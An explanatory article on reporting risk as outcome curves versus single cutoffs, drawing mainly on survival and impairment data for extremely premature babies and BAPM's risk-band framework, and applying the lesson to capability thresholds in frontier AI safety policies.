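# Outcome curves and single cutoffs: how to report the chance that an AI model leads to a dangerous outcome

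## What is the difference between a cutoff and an outcome curve?

An outcome curve gives the probability of a stated outcome at each level of a measured scale. A cutoff is a single value on such a scale that divides cases into two classes, such as pass and fail. People use both on scales such as exam marks, blood pressure and weeks of pregnancy. For example, a university can publish a pass mark for its entrance exam, or the share of students at each mark who later finished their degree.

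Doctors who care for extremely premature babies publish survival rates by the week of pregnancy at which the baby was born. Companies that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, instead mostly report whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Let *s* be the level on the scale. The outcome curve is P(outcome | *s*), the probability of the outcome given level *s*. A cutoff *c* assigns one class if *s* is at least *c* and another if it is lower. The outcome does not appear in that rule. Whoever chose *c* presumably had some belief about what happens above and below it, but a reader who receives only the class has to take that belief on trust.

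### Gestational age and the limit of viability

Gestational age is the length of a pregnancy in weeks and days, which doctors by convention count from the start of the woman's last menstrual period. They write 22 weeks and 3 days as 22+3. In *Periviable Birth* (2017), ACOG and SMFM, two American professional bodies for pregnancy care, explain that "24 weeks" means the whole span from 24+0 to 24+6.

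Gestational age is an estimate. According to the British Association of Perinatal Medicine's national framework, *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026), an ultrasound scan between 10+0 and 13+6 weeks gives the age to within 5 days in 95% of cases. Later scans are less accurate, and by 26 weeks the uncertainty is 12–14 days.

A premature baby's chance of survival rises steeply over a few weeks of gestation, so people speak of a "limit of viability", the point at which a baby could live outside the womb. Definitions differ. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* defines it as the earliest age at which an infant has "a chance" of survival with intensive care. *Survival assessment in extremely preterm neonates in a middle-income setting* requires a significant chance, and other writers require even odds. Each definition sets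 a probability of survival, and the limit is the week of gestation at which babies reach it. The limit of viability is therefore a cutoff on an outcome curve, and it moves when care improves or when somebody picks a different probability.

The cutoff for viability has fallen considerably. Swedish law in the 1960s and 1970s put it at 28 weeks, and *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants* records that doctors therefore did not treat babies born earlier. A rule like that also stops anyone from finding out what treatment before the cutoff could achieve. The World Health Organization now uses 22 weeks, but the cutoff varies even among rich countries. *A structured comparison and reflection on international position statements and professional guidance* (Peterson, Southwood and colleagues, 2025) compared guidelines from the ten countries that spend the largest share of their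 income on health and found limits from 22+0 to 25+6 weeks. Japanese guidance makes intensive care standard from 22+0 weeks, while French guidance treats 24+0 to 25+6 weeks as the range of uncertainty.

A baby's development doesn't change abruptly at any of these points. ACOG and SMFM note that outcomes at 23+6 may be closer to those at 24+0, a day later, than to those at 23+0, although the statistics group 23+6 and 23+0 in the same week. In Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues' *Decision-making at the borderline of viability* (2017), Dominic Wilkinson, a neonatologist and ethicist, objects to any policy that changes the decision to treat "at the stroke of midnight" between 23+6 and 24+0.

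### What a curve has to state

A probability attached to a week of pregnancy means very little until the reader knows four more things about it.

The curve depends on which outcome is counted. Survival until the baby leaves hospital has a different curve from survival without severe disability. The chance also depends on the denominator, the group in which the outcome is counted. For births at 22 weeks, BAPM put survival at about 8% of babies alive when labour starts, 10% of live births, 20% of babies who receive active treatment and 30% of those who reach a neonatal unit. BAPM advises choosing the denominator that fits the decision, so parents and doctors deciding whether to treat at birth should look at survival among babies who received treatment. The 30% figure is too high for that decision because it leaves out babies who died before admission.

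The conditions of care also affect the curve. A baby has a better chance in a hospital with its own intensive care unit and when the mother received steroids before the birth, so a curve from specialist centres will overstate the chances of a baby born elsewhere. A curve also needs an interval, a range of values that are plausible given the data, because some of its points rest on very few cases. British neonatal units discharged only 39 survivors born at 22 weeks in 2020 and 2021 together, so a few different results would noticeably change the percentage.

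An outcome curve describes a group. ACOG and SMFM warn that estimates based on gestational age and birth weight are population averages, which cannot tell us for certain what will happen to one newborn.

### Capability evaluations and thresholds for AI

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. For dangerous abilities, the tasks include expert-level biology questions and hacking exercises on practice systems. Some evaluators also run trials in which novices attempt a piece of work with and without the model. The model's uplift is how much it raises the novices' chance of success.

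Developers compare such results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. The evaluation group METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it reviewed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When a model reaches a threshold, the company typically has to do more to prevent misuse by users and theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, most of the policies call for halting deployment or even development. Most of the thresholds are described in words, such as significant help to a person with basic technical training, and only a few companies rely heavily on test scores, so someone has to judge which results cross a threshold.

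A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that one could require that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries have numerical limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

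Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well prepared the rest of society is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers analyse risk mainly through capability assessments, which do not measure it directly. They do so because evaluators can already measure a model's abilities, whereas nobody can yet estimate the resulting harm with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

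### Four models and one cutoff

An invented example shows how a cutoff and an outcome curve report the same facts differently. Suppose a developer tests four models for hacking skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more triggers extra safeguards. Evaluators then recruit 100 novices for each model and give each novice one day to complete a set exercise on a practice network, with the model's help and with its refusals switched off.

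| Model | Test score | Verdict at a cutoff of 50 | Novices who succeed, out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | Below threshold | 3 | 1–8% |
| B | 52 | Above threshold | 5 | 2–11% |
| C | 70 | Above threshold | 35 | 26–45% |
| D | 95 | Above threshold | 92 | 85–96% |

Models A and B are nearly alike, and their intervals overlap so much that the trial gives no good reason to think B is more useful to a novice than A. Yet of the two, only B triggers the safeguards. Models C and D get the same verdict as B, although novices succeed about eighteen times as often with D as with B.

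The last two columns are points on an outcome curve, and they come with what a curve needs. The outcome is completion of the exercise, the denominator is all novices who started, and the conditions are one day of work and no refusals. To get from four points to a whole curve, an analyst has to assume a shape. A common choice is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

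P(success | *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − 75)/8))

Here 75 is the score at which half the novices succeed, and 8 controls how gradually the probability rises. The formula comes within half a percentage point of all four results. It gives about 13% for a model that scores 60, but nobody has tested such a model, so the accuracy of that figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Under the formula, one more point on the test adds about half a percentage point to a novice's chance of success around a score of 50, and about three percentage points around 75. The curve has no jump anywhere, and it is rather flat near the cutoff of 50. That cutoff can still be reasonable, since a developer who refuses to accept more than a one-in-twenty chance of success would set it at about 51. But a reader who sees only "above threshold" cannot tell whether the developer reasoned that way or chose 50 because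 it is a round number, and cannot tell B from D.

The example makes outcome curves look better than they would in practice. A novice who succeeds on a practice network may still be unable to damage a real one, and the table doesn't include how many people would try.

### Measuring, publishing and acting

What to measure, what to publish and when to act are separate choices, but people tend to conflate them when they argue about thresholds. A good argument about one choice often doesn't help to decide the others.

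Cutoffs and curves both depend on the scale, meaning what is measured. Gestational age is convenient and closely tied to prognosis, but it leaves a lot out. In Gillam and colleagues, Wilkinson describes two hypothetical babies, both at 24.3 weeks: a well-grown girl and a boy who has grown poorly. An American prediction tool puts the chance of death or profound impairment at 33% for her and 71% for him. For AI, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many thresholds rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios, with weak links to evidence about the world. This is an objection to the scale, so if it is right, it applies equally to a curve and a cutoff based on the same poor benchmark.

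Readers can work out the verdict from the curve, the model's score and the cutoff, but they can't recover the curve from the verdict. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and account for uncertainty, so that people know when they are getting close to one. Reporting only that Model A is "below threshold" would hide that it fell two points short.

It is hard to write a rule for when to act without some kind of cutoff, because a doctor either starts intensive care or does not, and a company either releases a model or holds it back. Neonatal medicine publishes outcome curves and still uses cutoffs. BAPM sorts babies into three risk groups, with boundaries based on the chance of a poor outcome instead of on the week of gestation alone, and in the middle group the parents' wishes guide the decision. The British nuclear limits also leave a middle band, in which operators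 must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues give a strong reason for fixing such limits early: a company that waits for the result will be tempted to argue that whatever it found is acceptable. That doesn't justify withholding the probabilities to which the company applied the limit. However, Koessler and colleagues also note that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. The same incentive could make published probabilities too low.

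It is still an open question whether AI evaluation reports should publish outcome probabilities, verdicts or both. The neonatal precedent does not settle it by itself, because doctors built their curves by counting past births, and they count more every year. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum points to a lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures. For now, evaluators can draw an honest curve mainly for outcomes they can stage and count, and its value depends on how closely those outcomes track the harm people fear.

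## What do survival figures from 22 to 28 weeks show?

Neonatal outcome curves come from counting births. In the United States, much of this counting is done by the Neonatal Research Network, a group of academic hospitals that keep a common register of extremely premature babies. Edward Bell, a neonatologist at the University of Iowa, led the network's study of 10,877 babies born at 22 to 28 weeks in 19 centres from 2013 to 2018, which JAMA published in 2022. NICHD, the US institute that funds the network, cautions in *Survival rate increases for extremely preterm infants in NIH-funded research network* that results from academic centres may not hold for all premature births in the country.

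In the table below, babies count as survivors if they left hospital alive or were still alive in hospital a year after birth. They count as actively treated if doctors tried at least one measure meant to sustain life, such as breathing support or chest compressions. Gains are in percentage points over the previous week of gestation.

| Week of birth | Survival, all live births | Gain | Share treated | Survival, treated babies | Gain |
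|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10.9% | – | 36.5% | 30.0% | – |
| 23 | 49.4% | 38.5 | 88.5% | 55.8% | 25.8 |
| 24 | 69.9% | 20.5 | 97.9% | 71.4% | 15.6 |
| 25 | 79.2% | 9.3 | 99.1% | 79.9% | 8.5 |
| 26 | 87.6% | 8.4 | 99.5% | 88.1% | 8.2 |
| 27 | 90.3% | 2.7 | 99.4% | 90.8% | 2.7 |
| 28 | 94.0% | 3.7 | 99.2% | 94.7% | 3.9 |

Survival among live births rises by 83 percentage points between 22 and 28 weeks of gestation, and 59 of those points come between weeks 22 and 24. After week 26, each extra week adds only three or four points. The gains shrink partly because survival cannot exceed 100%. The death rate among treated babies falls more evenly, by about a third per extra week on average. It was 70% for those born at 22 weeks, 44% at 23, 29% at 24 and 5% at 28. No week stands out as a natural place for a cutoff.

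The survival rates at 22 and 23 weeks are also the least certain. At 22 weeks, 60 of 549 live-born babies survived, which gives a 95% interval of 8.6–13.8%. The interval at 23 weeks is 46.4–52.4%. For treated babies, the intervals are 24.1–36.7% at 22 weeks and 52.7–59.0% at 23 weeks. The interval for treated babies at 22 weeks is wide because the network had outcomes for only 200 of them. All four intervals account only for chance, not for differences between hospitals, which are large.

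### How much of the rise comes from treatment decisions

Doctors treated about a third of the babies born at 22 weeks and nearly nine in ten of those born at 23 weeks. The jump in survival between the two weeks therefore mixes a difference in the babies' maturity with a difference in what doctors did. A simple identity separates them:

survival of live births = (share treated × survival if treated) + (share untreated × survival if untreated)

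The second term is almost zero, because only one of the network's 8,495 survivors had received no active treatment. At 22 weeks the first term is 36.5% × 30.0%, or about 11%. At 23 weeks it is 88.5% × 55.8%, or 49.4%.

If doctors had treated 22-week babies as often as 23-week babies, and 30.0% of those treated had still survived, survival among live births would have been 88.5% × 30.0%, or about 27%. That would have been about 146 survivors among the 550 births instead of 60. By this estimate, decisions about treatment account for about 16 points of the 38.5-point difference in survival between the two weeks, and higher survival among treated babies at 23 weeks accounts for the other 23 or so.

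The split depends on the question. If doctors had treated 23-week babies as rarely as 22-week babies, survival at 23 weeks would have fallen by about 29 points, because withholding treatment causes more deaths when the treatment is more likely to work. The 16-point figure is the relevant one for judging how much treating more babies at 22 weeks could have raised survival.

The 16-point estimate may still be too high, because doctors and parents did not choose at random which babies to treat. Rysavy, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants*, compared treated and untreated babies born in the same network between 2006 and 2011. At 22 weeks, the treated babies were slightly heavier (a median of 510 grams against 484), and their mothers were far more likely to have received steroids before the birth (28% against 5%), which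 improves a baby's chances. If the additional babies had survived at only half the rate of those whom doctors treated, the estimate would fall to 8 points. But steroids are often part of a plan to treat, so a hospital that meant to treat more babies would presumably have given steroids to more mothers. The difference in steroid use is therefore partly a result of the decision to treat.

Later births offer a rough check. Edwards and colleagues' *Survival of Infants Born at 22 to 25 Weeks’ Gestation Receiving Care* (2024) covers 22,953 American babies from the Vermont Oxford Network, a larger group of hospitals. From 2020 to 2022, doctors gave life support to 68.0% of the babies born at 22 weeks. If 30.0% of treated babies had survived, as before, about 20% of all 22-week babies would have lived. The actual figure was 24.9%, according to HealthDay's *Large Difference in Survival Seen for Preemies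 Born at 25 Versus 22* (2024). Care had improved and the hospitals were different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection. But survival after treatment evidently did not fall when doctors treated many more babies.

The same effect can move the steep part of a curve to another week. In an invented region, doctors treat 40% of babies born at 23 weeks, and 50% of those treated survive. At 24 weeks, doctors treat 85%, and 56% of those treated survive. Survival among live births then rises by 28 points, from 20% to about 48%, while survival among treated babies rises by only 6. A reader who sees only the figures for live births might conclude that a baby's prospects improve sharply at 24 weeks, when most of the rise comes from doctors treating more babies.

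### How a cutoff can confirm itself

Suppose a hospital does not treat babies born before 23 weeks. Those babies die, so the hospital's records show no survivors at 22 weeks. Doctors quote that figure to the next parents, who decline treatment, and the figure stays at zero, whether treatment could have saved none of the babies or 30% of them. Rysavy and colleagues call this a "self-fulfilling" prognosis. An AI test that gives a model too little time or too few tools could mislead in a similar way.

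Hospitals in the network did differ this much. Rysavy and colleagues studied 4,987 babies without major malformations who were born before 27 weeks at 24 hospitals. Four hospitals treated no babies born at 22 weeks, while five treated every baby born from 22 to 26 weeks. Among the middle half of hospitals, the share of 22-week babies treated ranged from 7.7% to 100%. All untreated babies with a known outcome died within 24 hours of birth.

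The study then measured how much these differences explained differences in survival. After adjustment for birth weight, sex, steroids and other characteristics, the hospital of birth accounted for about 13% of the variation in survival among babies born at 22 and 23 weeks. That share fell to about 3% when the statistical model also included each hospital's treatment rate, so treatment rates accounted for 78% of the variation between hospitals. They accounted for 22% at 24 weeks and almost none at 25 and 26 weeks, when nearly every hospital treated nearly every baby.

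This is strong evidence that survival at 22 and 23 weeks was low partly because many babies weren't treated. It doesn't show that the hospitals that treated fewer babies were wrong to do so. Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether the differences came from hospital policy, local culture or families' wishes, and some parents will refuse treatment even with good information. Survival also depends on more than the decision to treat. Among hospitals that treated every baby at 24 weeks, adjusted survival ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%.

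Regional data show a similar pattern. *Association of Active Postnatal Care With Infant Survival Among Periviable Infants* (Silva, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) covered 41,707 American babies and found higher survival among those born at 22 weeks in regions that gave them more active care, although the correlation was only moderate.

A cutoff can also make results look better than they are. A Saudi hospital described in *Twenty-five-year trends in mortality and major morbidity* used to resuscitate babies born at 22 to 24 weeks only if they weighed more than 500 grams. The median weight of 22-week babies in the American network was 480 grams, so that rule would exclude more than half of them. The smaller babies never reached the Saudi hospital's intensive care unit, so its survival statistics left them out. After the hospital dropped the weight limit in 2019, it admitted more of the most immature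 babies, which lowered its overall survival rate even though survival at 27 to 31 weeks remained excellent.

### Which babies to count

The British figures for 22 weeks in the previous section (8%, 10%, 20% and 30%) are all based on the same survivors. BAPM's rounded percentages imply that of 1,000 babies alive when labour starts, about 800 are born alive, 400 receive active treatment, 270 reach a neonatal unit and 80 go home. The survival rate rises from 8% to 30% only because each step leaves out babies who died or whom doctors did not treat.

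Comparisons between countries easily go wrong because survival rates can count different groups of babies. Published survival rates at 22 weeks are 30% in both the US and Britain, but the American figure covers all treated babies and the British one covers only those admitted to a neonatal unit. Among treated babies, the British rate is 20%. Among live births, the two countries' rates are similar, at 10% and 10.9%, because British doctors treated a larger share of babies but a smaller share of the treated babies survived. The figures also cover different years, with the British ones coming from 2020 and 2021.

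Whether survival is measured among treated babies or all live births matters much less later in pregnancy. In the American network, survival is higher among treated babies by 19 percentage points at 22 weeks, 6 at 23, 1.5 at 24, and less than 1 from 25 weeks onwards. The gap shrinks because almost every baby receives treatment at the later weeks, which makes the two groups almost the same.

### What dating errors do to the curve

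Using a survival curve by week also requires knowing the gestational age, and Rysavy and colleagues put the margin of error at five days or more for most pregnancies. Among treated babies in the network, survival rises by nearly four percentage points a day between weeks 22 and 23, so a five-day error there changes the survival estimate by about 18 points. Between weeks 27 and 28, the same error changes it by less than three points.

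Suppose dating errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them are within five days, and true ages are spread evenly. Then about two in five babies recorded at 22 weeks and 6 days (22+6) have really reached 23 weeks, and a similar share of those recorded at 23+0 have not. More than a quarter of the babies recorded in a given week belong in a different week. These errors make the published curve somewhat flatter than the true one and make a strict rule at 23+0 hard to defend on biological grounds.

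Rysavy and colleagues nevertheless found that babies born in the last two days of week 22 or week 23 were significantly more likely to receive treatment than those born earlier in the same week. They suggest that doctors and families "round up" as the next week approaches. Some increase is reasonable because a few more days in the womb improve a baby's chances, but a scan cannot reliably detect a two-day difference in gestational age.

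### Severe impairment has its own curve

Parents also care about outcomes other than survival. Rysavy and colleagues examined surviving children at 18 to 22 months of corrected age, which is counted from the due date. They classed an impairment as severe if a child had, for example, severe cerebral palsy, blindness in both eyes, or a cognitive score below 70 on a test with an average of 100. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all treated babies in their study. The last column gives BAPM's estimates of severe impairment among survivors, based on births between 2008 and 2018.

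| Week of birth | Survived | Survived without severe impairment | Survived with severe impairment | BAPM: survivors with severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 23.1% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 1 in 3 |
| 23 | 33.3% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 1 in 4 |
| 24 | 56.6% | 46.1% | 10.5% | 1 in 5 |
| 25 | 72.3% | 61.4% | 10.9% | 1 in 9 |
| 26 | 81.6% | 75.7% | 5.9% | 1 in 12 |

The risk of severe impairment among survivors falls with each week. But the share of all treated babies who survive with severe impairment stays between about 6% and 11%, and is higher at 25 weeks than at 22 because the rise in survival outweighs the lower risk among survivors. A doctor who quotes only the first figure will therefore give parents quite a different impression from one who quotes only the second. BAPM's risk groups avoid this problem by combining death and severe impairment into one poor outcome.

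The two sets of estimates are close, but they also differ in how they define "severe". BAPM sets the threshold for cognitive impairment at an IQ below 55, much lower than the American threshold of 70, but it includes some children with cerebral palsy whom the American definition leaves out.

There is very little evidence on impairment at 22 weeks. Bell's study had full assessments for only 29 children born at 22 weeks in 2013 to 2016, and 13 of them (45%) had no impairment or a mild one, compared with 31% of those born at 23 weeks. This difference doesn't show that earlier birth protects the brain, because the 95% interval for the 22-week figure runs from 28% to 62%, and the few babies who were treated and survived at that age were an unusual group. BAPM describes its estimate for 22 weeks as imprecise and believes the true risk is at least 30%.

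### How the curve has moved

Survival among babies born at 22 to 28 weeks in the American network rose from 76.0% in 2008–2012 to 78.3% in 2013–2018. It rose more at the earliest weeks, from 32.3% to 49.4% of live births at 23 weeks and from 6.6% to 10.9% at 22 weeks. The true gain at 22 weeks was probably a little larger, because the earlier figures left out babies who weighed less than 401 grams.

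The identity above can show roughly how much of the gains came from more frequent treatment and how much from better survival after treatment. Rysavy and colleagues found that in 2006 to 2011, doctors treated 71.8% of babies born at 23 weeks, and 33.3% of the treated babies survived. If only the treatment rate had then risen to 88.5%, survival among live births would have gone from about 24% to 29%. It actually rose to 49.4%, so most of the increase must reflect better survival after treatment. At 22 weeks, more frequent treatment explains slightly more than half of the improvement. The comparison is approximate because Rysavy and colleagues followed babies for longer and excluded those with major malformations.

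Treatment at 22 weeks has since become common in the United States. The share of 22-week babies receiving active treatment rose from 28.8% in 2014 to 78.6% in 2023, according to research by the epidemiologist Nansi Boghossian and colleagues, which the University of South Carolina reports in *Increased efforts are shifting the point of viability to 22 weeks' gestation* (Bluvas, 2025). National death records are consistent with this increase. *U.S. infant mortality, by gestational age, 2015–2023* found that mortality fell significantly at 22 and 23 weeks and remained stable at other gestational ages. Survival at 24 weeks improved similarly in the late 2000s, when resuscitation at that age became more common.

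Survival without serious complications is still much less common than survival. In the 2020 to 2022 data that HealthDay reported, 82.0% of babies born at 25 weeks survived, and 43.2% survived without severe complications. At 22 weeks, 6.3% survived without severe complications.

Current survival curves also differ around the world. *Risk factors of early mortality within 72 hours of birth in neonates* cites survival rates among live births from 3.7% to 56.7% at 22 weeks and from 20.0% to 79.3% at 23 weeks. In 21 neonatal units in Shenzhen, China, *Survival without major morbidity in extremely preterm infants* recorded survival of 27% at 23 weeks, 39% at 24 and 68% at 25. Each of these figures is closer to the American figure for treated babies born a week earlier than to the one for the same week. None of the seven Shenzhen babies admitted at 22 weeks survived, but with so few babies, this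 is compatible with a true survival rate as high as about 35%.

Survival at a single hospital can be far above the average. The University of Iowa reported that 41 (66%) of the 62 babies it resuscitated at 22 weeks between 2014 and 2024 survived. It has also begun to treat selected babies born at 21 weeks, below every limit of viability in the national guidelines. *Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks’ Gestational Age* (Hyland, Mat and colleagues, 2025) describes all 22 babies born alive there at that age between January 2010 and February 2025. Doctors tried to resuscitate 17, of whom six went home, ten died and one was still in hospital when the study ended.

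Six of 17 is 35%, slightly above the American network's rate for treated babies a week older, but the 95% interval runs from 17% to 59%. The babies were also a selected group. The hospital did not offer resuscitation to those with significant malformations, and half of the treated babies had reached at least 21+5. The rate is 27% among all live births, and about 2% if one also counts the 230 stillbirths the hospital recorded at 21 weeks. All six children who went home needed extra oxygen, though none had needed a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for breathing. Their development in later childhood is not yet known.

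All of the survivors were born in 2020 or later. The hospital's survival rate at 21 weeks was zero from 2010 to 2019, but Hyland and colleagues record only three attempts at resuscitation in that period. Even if each attempt had had a 35% chance of success, there would have been about a 27% chance that all three failed.

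## How do doctors decide on treatment from a graded curve?

British doctors used to decide whether to resuscitate extremely premature babies based mainly on the week of pregnancy. *The Management of Babies born Extremely Preterm* (Wilkinson, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2008) set out the rules for the British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM). If a baby's gestational age was certain and below 23 weeks, doctors were not to resuscitate. Parents could ask to discuss the outlook with a second senior member of the team.

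BAPM dropped that rule in October 2019. Its new framework let doctors consider active treatment from 22+0 weeks, after assessing the baby's risk and talking with the parents (Smith, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of national guidance on survival for babies born at 22 weeks’ gestation*). Survival had improved by then. The expected rate for treated babies born at 23 weeks was two in ten in the 2008 guidance and four in ten by 2019, according to Infant Journal's *BAPM publishes framework on extreme preterm birth*. A revision in February 2026 kept the 2019 approach and explained it in more detail.

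BAPM's 2019 framework lowered the earliest week for treatment from 23 to 22 and made the baby's overall risk the main basis for the decision. Because both changes came at once, the results since 2019 don't isolate the effect of deciding by risk.

### What the week leaves out

*Intensive Care for Extreme Prematurity* (Tyson, Parikh and colleagues, 2008), an earlier American study, measured how much doctors miss when they look only at gestational age. It followed 4,446 babies born at 22 to 25 weeks in the Neonatal Research Network between 1998 and 2003. Doctors put 3,702 of them on a ventilator. Among these babies, being a girl, being a single baby, exposure to steroids before birth, and each extra 100 grams of birth weight each lowered the risk of death or profound impairment by roughly as much as one more week in the womb.

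The study reports these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the number a factor multiplies those odds by. For death or profound impairment, the ratios were 0.61 for each extra 100 grams, 0.55 for a girl, 0.54 for steroids, 0.76 for a single baby and 0.66 for a birth at 25 weeks instead of 24.

Take two babies born midway between 24 and 25 weeks. One is a twin boy of 525 grams whose mother received no steroids. Tyson and colleagues put his risk of death or profound impairment at 87%, which is odds of about 6.7 to 1. The other is a single girl of 750 grams whose mother did receive steroids. Her odds are:

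6.7 × 0.61^2.25 × 0.55 × 0.54 × 0.76 ≈ 0.5

That is a probability of 33%. The odds for these two babies of the same age differ more than thirteenfold, whereas going from 22 to 25 weeks changes the odds only about fivefold.

To test the predictions, Tyson and colleagues sorted the ventilated babies into 24 groups by weight, sex, steroids and single or multiple birth. Predictions from gestational age alone differed from a group's actual rate of death or profound impairment by 11.2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 30. With all five factors, the average error was 3.2 points and the largest was 14. The researchers tested the predictions on the same babies they had used to derive them, so errors for new babies would probably be somewhat larger.

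Predictions for individual babies improved much less. The week-only model correctly ranked a baby who did well above one who did badly about 70% of the time, and the five-factor model about 75%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With more factors, doctors can tell parents much more accurately how babies like theirs have fared, but only slightly more accurately whether their own baby will live.

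Doctors in the network don't seem to have used all of this information. They ventilated 65% of the girls and 74% of the boys born at 23 weeks, although the girls had the better chance. After adjustment for prognosis, girls born at 22 to 25 weeks were significantly less likely than boys to receive intensive care.

A baby's prognosis also changes after birth. *Deaths in a Modern Cohort of Extremely Preterm Infants* (Juul, Wood and colleagues, 2022) studied 941 American babies in a drug trial who were born at 24 to 27 weeks. Of those born at 24 weeks, 21% died in hospital, compared with 7% of those born at 27 weeks. But a 24-week baby who survived 14 days had a remaining risk of about 8%, close to the 6% for a baby born at 27 weeks. With each week a baby survived, its risk fell to roughly that of babies born one to two weeks later. The intervals are wide (3–13% and 1–11%), and the study leaves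 out babies who died before their parents could enrol them. Still, half of the deaths came in the first ten days, so a figure quoted at birth soon goes out of date.

### The 2026 procedure

Under BAPM's 2026 framework, doctors date the pregnancy from an early scan, start from recent national results for babies born at that week of pregnancy, and then adjust for the particular pregnancy. The risk is higher for boys, twins, babies who have grown poorly and babies with malformations. It is also higher if the mother's waters broke very early or she has chorioamnionitis, an infection of the membranes around the baby. Steroids and magnesium sulphate before birth lower the risk, as does birth in a hospital with its own neonatal intensive care unit.

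Next, doctors place the baby in one of three bands, based on the chance of death or severe impairment despite treatment. If they do not try to prolong life, they give comfort care, which aims to spare the baby pain and distress and lets the parents hold their child.

| Band | Chance of death or severe impairment if treated | What doctors do | Typical babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high risk | Over 90% | Give comfort care and do not offer active treatment | All born before 22+0; those born at 22 weeks with unfavourable factors; some at 23 weeks |
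| High risk | 50–90% | Decide jointly with the parents, guided by their wishes | Those born at 22 or 23 weeks with favourable factors; some later babies with unfavourable ones |
| Moderate risk | Under 50% | Start active treatment and review it | Most born from 24+0; some at 23 weeks with favourable factors |

BAPM's national survival rates for treated babies, combined with its estimates of severe impairment among survivors, give an average chance of a poor outcome of about 86% at 22 weeks, 69% at 23, 45% at 24, 30% at 25 and 22% at 26. The average treated baby passes from the high to the moderate band between 23 and 24 weeks. At 22 weeks, the uncertainty in the survival rate alone gives a range of 82–90%, which reaches the upper cutoff. BAPM puts severe impairment at 24 weeks at one in five survivors in one place and one in seven in another, but the average baby is in the moderate band either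 way.

Doctors use judgement to adjust for other factors. BAPM gives them a chart instead of a formula, and leaves out chorioamnionitis and early rupture of the membranes because their diagnosis and effects vary too much. It wants the most senior doctors available to assess the risk. It says online calculators may help if they use recent data and the right denominator.

Doctors then counsel the parents, ideally with the obstetric and neonatal teams together. BAPM recommends stating both sides of a risk, for example that of ten babies treated in a situation like this, three would survive and seven would not. Doctors should also ask which outcomes the parents would find unacceptable, because families differ about disability. Where the risk is high, the choice depends largely on this conversation. In the other two risk bands, doctors explain what they recommend.

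The last step is to write a plan for either active treatment or comfort care, and everyone involved must know about it. Planning for active treatment can lower the risk, because the mother is given steroids and transferred to a better-equipped hospital. Doctors review the plan if the pregnancy continues, and again at birth. If a high-risk baby does not respond to a ventilator, doctors may decide that the risk is now extremely high and switch to comfort care.

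### Two babies in week 22

Two of BAPM's example cases show how babies born in the same week can fall in different bands.

A woman who is 22 weeks and 6 days pregnant arrives at a hospital with an intensive care unit, about to give birth. Her waters broke three weeks earlier, little fluid remains around the baby, and she has a fever that suggests infection. There is no time for steroids. The baby is a boy estimated to weigh 490 grams. BAPM places him at extremely high risk and recommends comfort care, although he is only a day short of 23 weeks.

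The other woman goes into labour at 22+3, in a hospital without an intensive care unit. Her baby, a girl, weighs an estimated 480 grams. If the birth were imminent, the baby too would be at extremely high risk. But there is no sign of infection, so doctors can try to delay labour with drugs, give steroids and move the mother to a specialist hospital. Labour resumes two days later, at 22+5. By BAPM's criteria, the girl is now at high risk, and her parents choose active treatment.

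The girl is a day younger than the boy and about as heavy. Any cutoff on gestational age that allowed treatment for her would also have allowed it for him. The 2008 rule would have excluded both from treatment.

However, BAPM does not give a percentage for either baby. A reader can see why his outlook is worse than hers, but not how the assessors decided that his risk was above 90% and hers below. Another team might set the boundary elsewhere.

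### The cutoffs that remain

BAPM changed its main cutoffs from weeks of gestation to the probability of a bad outcome. Parents can choose active treatment when that probability is 89% but not when it is 91%, even though nobody can estimate one baby's risk to within two points. *Opportunities and Challenges of Prognostic Models for Extremely Preterm Infants* points out that guidelines based on prognosis still need clear cutoffs to mark the "grey zone" where parents decide.

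BAPM presents its bands as the consensus of its working group, although one can derive such a cutoff from the harms of treating and of not treating. The same percentages appear in a scheme that Dominic Wilkinson, who sat on the 2019 and 2026 working groups, described in Gillam and colleagues. Wilkinson started from the weeks at which doctors already agreed that parents should have a say and used outcome data to convert those weeks into probabilities. The 50% and 90% lines therefore partly reflect the older practice of deciding by the week.

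Unlike cutoffs on weeks of gestation, cutoffs on probability don't need rewriting when care improves. In Wilkinson's 2017 scheme, the average 22-week baby had a risk of at least 90%, and the average 24-week baby was in the optional band. On the recent British figures, both have moved down a band, with the percentage cutoffs unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two schemes define severe disability slightly differently.

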